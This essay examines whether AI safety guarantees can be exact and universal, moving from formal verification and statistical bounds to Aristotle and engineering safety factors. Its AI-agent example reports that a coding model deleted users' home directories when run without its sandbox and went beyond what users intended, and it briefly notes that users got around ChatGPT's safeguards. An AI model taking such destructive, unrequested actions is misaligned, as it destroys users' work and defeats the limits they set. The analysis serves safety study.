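# Whether AI safety assurance can yield exact, universally valid guarantees

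## What a safety guarantee says

AI safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do similar work for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, relying on testing, calculation, written standards and a good deal of experienced judgement. Some AI researchers want something stronger, a guarantee that a system has a stated property in every case of a stated domain, given stated assumptions. Computer scientists disagree about how exact such guarantees can be and how widely they can apply. Related, older questions appear in the philosophy of engineering and in Aristotle's account of which subjects allow exact knowledge.

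*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work). The paper's reasons are that no machine, however clever, can do what is provably impossible, and that cheap hardware can check a proof reliably. Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols and rules, that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world, and that the most anyone will get is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it.

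Much of this quarrel turns on what exactly somebody is claiming, so it helps to have a small case at hand. Take an AI agent, meaning a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little human oversight. This one writes code, and its owner allows it to write files only inside one folder. The owner might make any of these claims about it:

- The operating system blocks every write outside the folder.
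- The agent deletes a needed file in fewer than 1 task in 1,000.
- The agent does no harm.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is one such product. By default, it runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the default settings restrict file edits to the current workspace and switch off network access.

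### The form of the claim

A guarantee has a form with blanks in it:

> For every case x in domain D, if assumptions A hold, system S has property P.

The sentence has no definite meaning until each letter has a definite value. The domain D can be very large or very small. Researchers often prove that neural networks have local robustness, which *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the output staying the same under small changes to the input. For an image classifier, D might then contain only one photograph and all its near-copies. The assumptions A deserve the most suspicion. The sentence is a conditional, so if A is false in some case, the guarantee remains true but gives no information about that case.

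There is also a statistical form, for systems that sometimes fail:

> If the cases come from a stated source and assumptions A hold, then, with confidence 1−δ, system S lacks property P in at most a fraction ε of cases.

Here ε is the failure rate that the claim allows, and δ is the risk of an unlucky sample. A method with δ = 0.05 yields a false bound at most 5 percent of the time. People often leave δ out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If failures come independently and at a constant rate, a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving its first million without a failure, so the test supports the bound with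 only about 63 percent confidence. Reaching 95 percent would take about three million miles without a failure.

### The vocabulary of testing and proof

Testing means running the system on chosen cases. A single failure is enough to refute a claim about every case, but however many tests the system passes, it may still fail in a case nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT underwent months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

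A specification is a precise statement of the property P that the system must have. "Any attempt to write to a location outside the folder fails" is almost precise enough to be a specification. "Treat the user's files sensibly" is too vague, because two careful people could disagree about whether the agent had done it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification. The model describes, in logic, what the program can do at each step, and the proof covers every possible run, including those no tester would have thought of. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, says that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantee therefore holds only if the assumptions do. The statement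 also says that current models and methods do not allow strong assurance of this kind about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. The candidates it lists for proof are things around the AI model: code the model has written, the software that connects it to its tools, and measures that contain it, such as the restriction to one folder.

A world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, but people usually care about outcomes. When an agent outputs a command, for example, they care about what happens to somebody's work as a result.

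A method of checking is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything true of the kind it treats. For example, a checker might read each of the agent's scripts before the script runs and reject any whose file locations it cannot work out in advance. That checker may well be sound, but it is incomplete because it will reject many harmless scripts. A checker that rejects everything is also sound, but it is useless. For safety, people generally prioritize soundness and accept some incompleteness, though this can have drawbacks. Participants in the workshop that Alur and colleagues report on worried that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could become overcautious and, as a result, less safe.

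The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. For the folder, it includes the processor, the settings file that names the folder, the program that checks the proof, and the core of the operating system, unless somebody has verified that core. A proof shrinks the trusted base, sometimes greatly, but never eliminates it.

### Universal over what, and exact in what sense

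"Universally valid" means holding in all cases, but people use the phrase without saying which cases they mean. Proofs about programs usually cover all inputs. Covering all environments is more demanding. The self-driving car's clean record comes from roads with certain drivers on them, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the assessment may no longer hold if people start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The far end of their scale of world models is a safety specification that holds in every possible world, with no model of the actual one. A property of a program's own output might hold that broadly, but a property that mentions people or roads almost certainly won't.

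A safety guarantee can also stop holding over time because inputs drift. The same authors argue that using powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so a developer should assume drift from the outset. Even the claim about the operating system holds only until an update changes the code.

A safety guarantee should also specify whether it covers successor versions of the system, which are easy to forget because the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that, in agentic coding tasks, the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though absolute rates remain low. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss, in browsing and professional settings. These findings come from different tests, so they don't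 establish a trend, but they make it hard to defend applying one version's failure rate to the next without new evidence.

Exactness is different from universality. Once its assumptions are granted, an exact guarantee has no exceptions within its domain and no probability of error. That domain can be extremely narrow, as in a proof about one photograph and its near-copies. A rule can also be very broad but inexact. "People who keep backups don't lose their work" applies in every office in the world, but it has exceptions that nobody has listed in advance. Aristotle described such rules as holding *hōs epi to polu*, "for the most part".

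A theorem can be exact even when it describes something that holds only most of the time. Suppose a mathematician proves that a storage scheme with random elements loses a given file with probability at most 1 in 1,000. If the assumptions hold, the bound is certain to be correct, although the scheme may still lose the file. A statistical guarantee adds a second source of uncertainty, because its bound comes from a sample and may be false. The exact claim is then that the sampling method produces a false bound with probability at most δ.

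In the literature, "guaranteed" covers claims of different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues count as a safety guarantee either a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to a model of the world, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases. The estimate is much weaker than the proof, because convergence alone does not establish how far off the estimate is when it has to be used. Alur and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two stronger kinds. In their account, worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment, while probabilistic guarantees are more feasible but can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about which inputs will occur.

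### Filling in the blanks

With the vocabulary in place, the claims about the agent come out as follows.

| | Folder claim | Deletion claim | Harm claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System S | The operating system and its sandbox settings | One version of the agent, with its settings | The agent, plus whoever uses what it makes |
| Domain D | Every write request from the agent or a program it starts | Tasks from a stated source | Everything the agent may affect, with no end date |
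| Assumptions A | The sandbox is on; the trusted base works | The test tasks resemble the tasks in use | The world model is accurate enough |
| Property P | A write outside the folder fails | The agent deletes no needed file (ε = 0.001) | No harm |

The folder claim is the most promising, largely because its system S does not include the AI model. The operating system blocks the write whether the model is brilliant, confused or hostile. Someone patient enough could try to prove the claim, but its weak point is A.

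In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained that this most commonly happened when the user had switched on full access and was running Codex without the sandbox (quoted in Willison 2026). The model tried to change the setting that records the location of the user's home directory so that it could set up a temporary directory, and then deleted the home directory itself by mistake. The folder claim did not apply in those cases because it assumes that the sandbox is on. Anyone who had remembered the claim but not its assumption was unprotected. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex explains that users can approve a command with full access when the model cannot run it inside the sandbox, so people have a reason to lift the restriction deliberately whenever it interferes with their work.

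Even with the sandbox on, the agent can destroy everything inside the folder without violating the folder claim. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous operation. The deletion claim is therefore needed too, but both D and P are problematic for it.

P uses the word "needed" without specifying by whom or as of when, so a tester has to replace it with something measurable. OpenAI's evaluation of destructive actions measured whether the model preserved changes the user had made. That is a sensible substitute, but it leaves out a file that the user did not touch this week and will want next month.

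The problem with D is that a failure rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent. OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, an agent deletes a needed file in 1 task in 2,000 when the user leaves the files alone, and in 1 task in 200 when the user is editing alongside it. If a tenth of all tasks involve such editing, the overall rate is 0.95 in 1,000 and D is true. If a fifth do, the rate is 1.4 in 1,000 and D is false, although the agent hasn't changed. About 3,000 test tasks without a deletion would support D at 95 percent confidence, but only for the mix of tasks tested.

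The public record of the July deletions has the same gap. The Decoder reported "a handful" of cases, but without the number of tasks in which they occurred, that count gives no value for ε. It also reported OpenAI's view that such deletions are extremely rare but should not happen at all. Meeting that standard would require a universal guarantee, which no measured rate can provide.

The problems with the harm claim start at P and affect every other row. The definitions of safety that Alur and colleagues collected range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". The workshop participants agreed that the degree of harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. For the agent, the same delete command may remove a scratch file or the only copy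 of a thesis.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite several theoretical proposals for formally defining harm and causation, but such definitions are hard to apply. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and find that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts in complicated ways. Code raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent writes a program for calculating drug doses with a unit error, and a clinic runs it. The folder claim and the deletion claim both still hold, because every write stayed inside the folder and no file went missing.

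The usual workaround is to replace "harm" with narrower properties that can be written down, such as no writes outside the folder, no network connections and no deletion without a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything that people might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for limited properties like these are at level 3, and a proof can use them. But a proof that the agent satisfies every property on the list does not show that the list rules out all harm. That is a question of validation, which Song and colleagues define as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society.

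## Exact knowledge and rules that hold for the most part in Aristotle

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) begins his inquiry into how to live by warning readers how exact an answer to expect. He says people should seek different degrees of precision in different subjects, just as artisans produce work of different precision. Noble and just acts vary so much that they seem to be noble and just only by convention. Good things vary too, since wealth has destroyed some people and courage has destroyed others. "Wealth is good for you" therefore holds only for the most part, and anyone who reasons from such premises should expect conclusions that also hold only for the most part. An educated person looks for as much precision as the subject allows, so it would be foolish to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician or to demand strict proofs from an orator.

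A few chapters later Aristotle compares a carpenter with a geometer. Both look for the right angle, but the carpenter wants it only as far as it is useful for his work, while the geometer wants to know what it is. This is a different reason for inexactness, because the carpenter could make his corner more exact but doesn't need to, whereas the question of whether wealth is good for people has no answer without exceptions.

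Aristotle goes further in Book II, chapter 2. General accounts of conduct are inexact, and accounts of particular cases are even less exact, because no craft or set of instructions covers them. Agents have to judge what suits the occasion themselves, as doctors and navigators do. A helmsman may know that he should shorten sail when the wind rises, but he still has to decide whether this wind is strong enough, given his cargo and the headland he has to clear. If someone gives him a further rule about headlands, he has to decide whether that rule applies. Aristotle is therefore claiming that the agent's rules have exceptions and also that no further rule lets him reliably recognize them. The second claim is stronger, because someone could accept that there are exceptions and still think that a long enough rulebook would cover them.

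### Why universal law needs equity

Aristotle's most careful treatment of the rulebook idea concerns law. Book V, chapter 10 begins with a puzzle about equity (*epieikeia*), the fairness that sometimes departs from the letter of the law. People praise equity as just, but the law it departs from is also just. Aristotle answers that laws have to be written in universal terms, and on some matters nobody can do that correctly. The lawgiver provides for the usual case, knowing that errors will follow. Aristotle attributes these errors to the nature of the matter, not to the law or the lawgiver. When the wording covers a case that it shouldn't, the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have if he had been there.

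In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with an iron instrument. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring is guilty under the law's wording, although he hasn't done the kind of wrong the law is meant to punish. The lawgiver could try to specify which sizes and kinds of iron object count, but Aristotle thinks a lifetime would be too short to list them.

A law amended to exclude rings would still be universal, and sooner or later it would wrongly excuse a man who had sharpened his ring. A finite list of amendments might be complete, but it would be very hard for whoever writes it to know that, so a judge would still be needed.

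Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. The lawgiver's purpose still guides the judge, so he isn't free to decide as he likes. A medical rule fails when the remedy doesn't work, whereas a law fails when someone applies it perfectly and reaches an unjust verdict. Better knowledge of causes might help the doctor, but the judge in the ring case already has all the facts.

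### Knowledge, craft and practical wisdom

In Book VI Aristotle sorts the ways people arrive at truth, partly by whether the things they think about could be otherwise.

For Aristotle, scientific knowledge (*epistēmē*) in the strict sense concerns things that cannot be otherwise. It consists of demonstrations, which are deductions from first principles that explain why a conclusion must hold. His favourite example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. *Aristotle on Demonstrative Knowledge* (2025) reconstructs the demonstration roughly as follows: all triangles have a certain essential nature, whatever has that nature has angles equal to two right angles, so all triangles do. Aristotle repeatedly insists on the necessity, although the philosopher Joshua Mendelsohn finds his reasons hard to make out.

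Craft (*technē*) is the ability to make things by true reasoning. It concerns things that may or may not come to exist and that originate in the maker. Practical wisdom (*phronēsis*) also concerns what could be otherwise, but it is about acting well and has no product apart from the action. A virtuous act must be chosen for its own sake, whereas a house can be good whatever its builder's motives.

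These definitions suggest an argument against exact rules in any craft:

1. Craft concerns things that can be otherwise.
2. Things that can be otherwise admit, at best, rules that hold for the most part.
3. Therefore craft has no exact universal rules.

Aristotle doesn't set out the argument in this form, but premise 1 is close to his wording. The problem is that "can be otherwise" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* separates using a medical example from the *Metaphysics*. A doctor reasons backwards from health. The patient will be healthy if his body reaches an even state (translators write "homogeneity"), it will reach that state if it is warm, and the doctor can warm it. Whether this patient gets warm could be otherwise, because it depends on the doctor. Whether warmth produces the even state could also be otherwise, because something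 unusual may interfere. If the links from warmth to health held by necessity and only the doctor's action were contingent, he would have almost complete control over health.

Book VI's definition of craft establishes only that the product may or may not exist. Premise 2 also requires links between action and product that can fail, so the argument changes the meaning of "can be otherwise" halfway through.

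Building is a counterexample to premise 2 as it stands. Any triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 units has a right angle, so a builder who marks out those lengths gets a square corner. He decides whether to make the corner, but the rule has no exceptions. A craft can therefore use an exact universal rule, and the conclusion is false as well.

Aristotle still has a good reply, which is that corners are made of matter. In *Metaphysics* II he says that one shouldn't expect mathematical accuracy about things that contain matter. Suppose a builder measures sides of 3 and 4 metres but makes the 5-metre diagonal 5 millimetres too long. The angle comes out at about 90.12 degrees, and the far end of the 4-metre wall is about 8 millimetres out of place. The theorem remains true, since the sides weren't exactly 3, 4 and 5, but it can't by itself give the builder the corner he wanted. This supports the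 narrower conclusion that a craft may use exact rules but, where the material can interfere, has no exact rule that leads from what the craftsman does to the product he wants.

The word "universal" in the conclusion also causes difficulty. In *Metaphysics* I.1 Aristotle makes the grasp of universals a mark of craft. A person with experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain disease. A person with the craft judges that it helps everyone of a certain type, such as bilious people with a burning fever, and knows why. Knowing why also enables craftsmen to teach. Aristotle grants that a doctor with only experience may do better than one with only theory, because doctors treat individuals such as Callias, not types. Still, the rules of medicine are universal in the sense that they cover every patient of the type, even though they are not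 exact.

Aristotle still allows that an inexact rule can be a kind of knowledge. In *Posterior Analytics* I.30 he says that what happens by chance cannot be demonstrated, but what holds for the most part can. If the premises hold for the most part, so does the conclusion. In *Metaphysics* VI he says that all knowledge is of what holds always or for the most part. That gives *epistēmē* a second, weaker sense, which includes regularities in nature that have exceptions. Medicine can never be knowledge in the strict sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the line between craft and this weaker kind of knowledge is much less clear than *Nicomachean Ethics* VI suggests.

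### A frequency, or a nature that something can hinder

Scholars disagree about what "for the most part" means, and its meaning affects what a demonstration from such premises could prove. On the statistical reading, "warmth restores the even state for the most part" means that warmth does so more often than not. Hull (2022), in *The Machines of Daedalus*, argues against this reading, which he finds in Paolo Crivelli's work. Hull thinks such a statement describes a capacity that belongs to a thing's essence, and how far the thing realises that capacity under given conditions, including which impediments are present or absent.

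There is good textual evidence that Aristotle uses "for the most part" to describe frequency. In the *Topics* he says that the contrary of what holds for the most part is comparatively rare. For example, if people are for the most part bad, good people are rare. He can hardly mean that people turn out bad when nothing hinders their nature. His account of chance also supports the frequency reading. Dudley's *Aristotle's Views on Chance and Their Contemporary Relevance* explains chance events as unusual events that seem significant for some human goal, and Aristotle contrasts such events with what happens always or for the most part.

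The *Prior Analytics* supports the natures reading. Aristotle's examples there of what holds for the most part include a person's hair going grey, and he connects the phrase with what belongs to a thing naturally. The frequency reading also makes his claim in *Posterior Analytics* I.30 false. Suppose that warmth produces the even state in 90 patients out of 100, and that 900 of all 1,000 patients in the even state recover. The 90 warmed patients might all be among the 100 who don't. Then most warmed patients reach the even state and most patients in the even state recover, but most warmed patients do not recover. Even if each link works independently nine times out of ten, a chain of seven links works less than half the time.

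If the statements are about capacities, the reasoning is valid. Warmth leads to the even state if nothing interferes, and the even state leads to health if nothing interferes, so warmth leads to health if nothing interferes at either step. Ethics might then contain demonstrations too, a possibility that Winter (1997) discusses in *Aristotle, hos epi to polu relations, and a demonstrative science of ethics* and Henry (2015) in *Holding For the Most Part*. The drawback is that a rule could be true "for the most part" even if what it describes rarely happens. Hull accepts this and gives the example "wealth is beneficial", which he thinks is true even if few people are wealthy, because wealth provides the conditions for people to use their political and rational capacities. This example gives his claim only weak support, because someone who favours the frequency reading would count only the wealthy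 people and might well find that most of them benefit.

The readings differ most in how they treat exceptions. If the rule is a statement of frequency, the exceptions are the remaining cases, and the rule gives no reason to expect them to have anything in common. If it describes a nature that something can hinder, every exception has a cause, and a doctor who finds the cause can improve the rule. Hull is optimistic about how far such improvement can go, at least in politics and ethics. He takes Aristotle's warnings about precision as prudent advice and argues that practical philosophy has no fixed limit on how exact it can become.

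A passage in *Metaphysics* VI.2 gives reason to doubt that optimism. Aristotle says that honey-water helps a feverish patient for the most part, and that nobody will be able to state the exceptions, for instance by saying that it fails "at the new moon". If it regularly failed then, the failure would itself happen always or for the most part. An exception that someone can state therefore becomes part of a better rule, and the accidental cases are whatever that rule still misses. The doctor can keep improving his rule, but he has no assurance that he will ever run out of exceptions.

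"Honey-water helps unless something prevents it" is empty if "something prevented it" just means that the patient didn't improve. The doctor needs to recognise at least some hindrances without waiting for the outcome. Aristotle probably didn't use "for the most part" in a single sense, since the *Topics* and the *Prior Analytics* treat it so differently. For demonstrations, though, he seems to need the reading on which natures can be hindered.

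### Exactness from measuring

Aristotle's teacher Plato had a different explanation of why some crafts are more exact than others. In the *Philebus*, Socrates says that without counting, measuring and weighing, the crafts would have only guesswork and senses trained by practice. Music depends heavily on such guesswork, as do medicine, farming, piloting and generalship. Building is more exact because it uses the most instruments, including the rule, lathe, compasses and line. Later in the dialogue, Socrates and his companion agree that a man who knew only the divine circle and sphere, and not the human ones builders use, would be ridiculous. They accept that people need the inexact crafts as well, even to find their way home.

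This ranking does not follow from the argument from contingency, because a house is just as contingent as a cure. Di Piazza (2016), in *The Uncertainty of Medicine*, observes that Plato divides crafts by whether their practitioners can measure, weigh and count, not by the nature of what they deal with. This criterion accounts well for the builder's right angle, and it implies that a craft could become more exact by acquiring better instruments.

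The Greek medical treatise *On Ancient Medicine* is traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, though most modern critics doubt that he wrote it. It points out that too little food can harm a patient as badly as too much, so the doctor has to aim at some measure. No number or weight fixes that measure, and the only guide is how the patient's body feels. The treatise therefore highly praises the physician who makes only small mistakes, since perfect accuracy is rare.

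Galen, a physician of the Roman period, thought that dosage showed the guesswork in medicine more clearly than anything else. Di Piazza reports his view that a doctor may know for certain that a patient needs a drug to purge yellow bile, and still not know how much to give. The doctor can weigh the drug very accurately, but patients differ in ways he cannot measure, so the weight doesn't determine the drug's effect. Measurement makes a craft exact only where the measurable quantities determine the result, as the lengths a builder measures determine the angle he wants. This makes Plato's explanation much closer to Aristotle's than it first appears.

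### When competence does not bring success

Later writers called crafts like medicine stochastic, from *stochazesthai*, to aim at a target. A medical handbook traditionally, but probably wrongly, attributed to Galen distinguishes practitioners who always reach their goal (carpenters, shipbuilders and architects) from those who reach it for the most part (doctors, orators, ship captains and archers). Di Piazza explains that the category let doctors defend medicine as a real craft without claiming that it was infallible.

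Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, distinguishes carpentry from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a carpenter who has the materials, tools and other conditions he needs builds a house by steps that each have a definite effect. If the house fails, he has made a mistake. A doctor may do everything in his power and still lose the patient through chance. Alexander therefore separates the doctor's task (*ergon*), which is to do everything possible towards a cure, from his goal (*telos*), which is the cure.

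Nobody can therefore judge a doctor's competence from one outcome. The patient may die after faultless treatment or recover despite bad treatment, so a critic has to look at what the doctor did. This doesn't excuse every bad doctor, because outcomes still count as evidence when there are enough of them. Suppose that correct treatment cures nine patients in ten, and that each patient's outcome is independent of the others. A good doctor with ten patients then has a 65 percent chance of losing at least one, so a single death is weak evidence against him. His chance of losing five or more is about 1 in 600, so five deaths would be a strong reason to suspect his methods, unless his patients were unusually sick.

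Alexander's contrast with carpentry depends heavily on the phrase "given materials". Hidden rot in a beam can bring down a house even if the builder followed every step. A competent builder never fails through chance if sound timber is one of the given conditions, but a doctor could claim the same if a responsive patient were one. Di Piazza notes that Aristotle never speaks of "stochastic crafts", and suggests this is because Aristotle saw something stochastic in every craft. If so, the builder's advantage over the doctor is a matter of degree, and much of it comes from being able to inspect the timber and reject bad pieces.

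## Whether engineering is a craft or an exact discipline

In Aristotle's example, a builder has an exact theorem but cannot count on making an exact corner. Modern writers still debate whether engineering is a craft or an exact discipline, and much of the debate is about how much of an engineer's competence can be written down. If engineering is a craft, a good engineer has skill that the rulebook leaves out, whereas in an exact discipline someone with only the rulebook can check a design and should reach the same verdict as its designer.

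### The case for craft

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explains that cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they start to fall. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so someone riding half as fast must turn four times as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it will not keep a beginner upright.

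This is good evidence that people can have a skill without knowing its rule, but the rule can still be useful to engineers, who have built robot bicycles that balance by calculating steering corrections. Polanyi's remarks on what he calls maxims are harder to answer. A maxim is a rule that helps only people who already have some of the skill, because applying it correctly is part of the skill. An example would be "Tighten the bolt until it is snug." An engineer can replace it with a torque setting, but then the mechanic has to judge whether the thread is clean enough for that setting to give the right tension.

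In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, argued against "technical rationality", the view that professionals take their goals as given and apply science to find the best means. In one of his examples, engineers have techniques for building a road once officials know which road they want. But deciding which road to build involves geography, money and politics all at once, and Schön thinks no technique can turn that decision into a well-defined problem. If the crew hits soft ground during construction, someone has to reconsider the route, and that person will probably be an engineer. This makes it harder to defend exactness by saying that engineering starts only after somebody has defined the problem.

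Billy Vaughn Koen, an engineer at the University of Texas, went furthest by claiming in *Discussion of the Method* (2003) that everything engineers use is a heuristic, an aid that is plausible but fallible and that nobody can conclusively justify. Heuristics may contradict each other, and the engineer chooses between them based on context. His examples range from rules of thumb about how many turns of thread a bolt needs to the general advice to allow a margin of safety.

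Koen also counts mathematics and logic as heuristics, which weakens his claim because the label then doesn't separate engineering from the exact disciplines. A narrower and more useful claim is that engineers may apply exact mathematics but have no proof that it fits the particular job.

### How pilots' opinions became a specification

*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), by the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti, gives the most detailed evidence that engineering is a craft, although its cases also support the view that engineering is an exact discipline. One case describes how American engineers worked out, between 1918 and 1943, what makes an aeroplane pleasant and safe to fly.

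At first, pilots had strong opinions about how aircraft handled and designers could calculate a good deal about stability, but nobody could connect the two. A very stable aircraft resists the pilot's control inputs as well as disturbances, and designers didn't know how much stability pilots wanted.

In 1919 Edward Warner and F. H. Norton, working for the government's aeronautics committee (the forerunner of NASA), began measuring stick forces and control positions in flight, which established what engineers could measure. In 1935 Warner was advising the Douglas company on a new airliner. After consulting pilots and engineers, he wrote a list of numerical requirements, some of them little more than informed guesses. One requirement concerned a slow rise and fall that aircraft make when the pilot leaves the controls alone, which theorists had studied for years. Hartley Soulé then measured this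 motion in several aircraft and compared the results with pilots' opinions of those aircraft. The opinions did not follow the measurements, so the motion turned out to matter little to pilots, despite its prominence in the theory.

Robert Gilruth and his colleagues tested more aircraft and found a quantity that pilots did care about, the force needed on the stick for each extra *g* of acceleration in a turn or pull-up. Gilruth's requirements, completed in 1941, called for less than 6 pounds per *g* for fighters and less than 50 for heavy bombers and transports. They also required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the airframe could safely take, so that a pilot would not break the aircraft by accident. A fighter with a load limit of 8 *g* can gain 7 *g* from level flight, which is 1 *g*. Its stick force must therefore be at least 30/7, or about 4.3 pounds per *g*, and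 less than 6.

Anyone with a force gauge and an accelerometer can check that requirement, and two people who check the same aircraft should agree. But no theory of flight yields the figure of 6 pounds. It came from how the controls felt to pilots, and it holds for human pilots and the kinds of controls that Gilruth tested. Engineers had turned skilled opinion into an exact test, but they still needed that opinion. When designers later moved to hydraulic controls, which pass no air forces back to the stick, they had to decide how much artificial resistance to add.

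### The case for exactness

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, thought design could become a science. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he complained that engineering schools taught physics and mathematics rigorously but had dropped design because it seemed to rely on intuition and recipes. He wanted a teachable theory of design, partly formal and partly empirical.

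In the formal part, the designer lists the quantities she can choose, the facts she can't change, the constraints, and a measure of how good a design is. She then searches for the choices that satisfy every constraint and score highest. Simon illustrates this with the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies the nutrients a person needs. In 1945 the economist George Stigler found, partly by trial and error, a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Two years later, mathematicians using a new exact method found one that cost $39.69 and could prove that no cheaper diet met the same constraints.

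Stigler's minimum-cost diet consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans, and he didn't recommend that anybody eat it. His method missed the minimum cost by 24 cents, a trivial error compared with leaving taste out of the problem. Schön makes essentially this objection to Simon by name, arguing that a science of design works on problems that somebody has already extracted from a confused situation.

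In a 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, Simon argued that designers make such problems solvable piece by piece. An architect with a vague commission breaks it into parts that are each definite enough to solve, and recalls further constraints along the way. This is a believable account of how architects work, but solving each part doesn't guarantee that together they will make the house the client needed. Although the phrase "science of design" suggests something more ambitious, Simon thought that designers usually can't find the best solution and should accept one that is good enough.

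Building codes are a more ordinary example of exact limits. The International Building Code, which many American states and cities adopt, generally limits the height of a stair riser to 7 inches. An inspector with a tape measure can apply that limit without knowing why people fall on stairs. As with Gilruth's 6 pounds, the check is exact, but the limit itself came from experience and a compromise with cost.

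### The safety factor

A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. Suppose a steel rod with a cross-section of 400 square millimetres holds up a platform. The steel starts to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so the rod's strength is 100 kilonewtons (kN). If the designer expects a load of 40 kN, the safety factor is 100/40, or 2.5.

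The margin covers several surprises at once. If the steel is 10 percent weaker than the supplier claimed, the strength falls to 90 kN. People might also crowd onto the platform and raise the load by 30 percent, to 52 kN. Rust might later remove a quarter of the rod, reducing its strength to 67.5 kN. The safety factor falls to 1.3, but the rod still holds, and the designer never had to predict which of these things would happen.

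Other surprises are harder to express as a percentage. A change to the hanger rods of a hotel walkway in Kansas City doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak, and the collapse in 1981 killed 114 people. In 1940 the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds pushing steadily on the deck, but not for a wind that made the deck oscillate, and a larger margin against the steady push would not have addressed that danger.

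Engineers can't derive the rod's factor of 2.5 from theory. In his nineteenth-century engineering manuals, William Rankine recommended about 3 for ordinary metalwork under a steady load and 6 under a moving one. American rules for large airliners generally use 1.5, because extra weight is expensive in an aircraft and makers control and inspect their materials closely. Engineers kept such factors when structures built to them stood up, raised them after failures, and lowered them when the margin looked wasteful. The support for any particular factor is therefore a record of structures similar enough in materials, workmanship and use to the one being designed.

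Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe these rules as ways of drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete data. They regard the rules as methods for making decisions, not as criteria for whether a decision is right. Engineers use them partly because the rules are simple and partly because engineers can't or won't wait for better data. On this view, a safety factor of 2.5 is a sensible way to choose a rod today but doesn't make the rod safe.

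Critics of safety factors think engineers can do better with probability. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* points out that load and resistance both vary, so their ratio varies too, and any single value of it has engineering significance only as a kind of average. The paper concludes that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor.

Calculating a probability of failure is attractive because it can distinguish between designs with the same safety factor. Suppose a steel rod's strength averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 8 kN, and its load averages 40 kN with a standard deviation of 12 kN, giving a safety factor of 2.5. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the margin between them averages 60 kN with a standard deviation of √(8² + 12²), or about 14.4 kN. The rod fails if the margin falls about 4.2 standard deviations below its average,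 which has a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. A rod of less consistent steel under a less predictable load could have the same averages, and so the same safety factor, but standard deviations of 20 kN for strength and 16 kN for load. Its probability of failure would be about 1 in 100.

That is a serious objection to relying on the factor alone, but the calculation includes only the variation somebody has put into it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a design mistake halves the first rod's strength. The halved rod fails about a fifth of the time, so the mistake adds a failure probability of around 1 in 5,000. This is more than ten times the figure from the careful calculation, and it depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000, for which the designer is unlikely to have good data.

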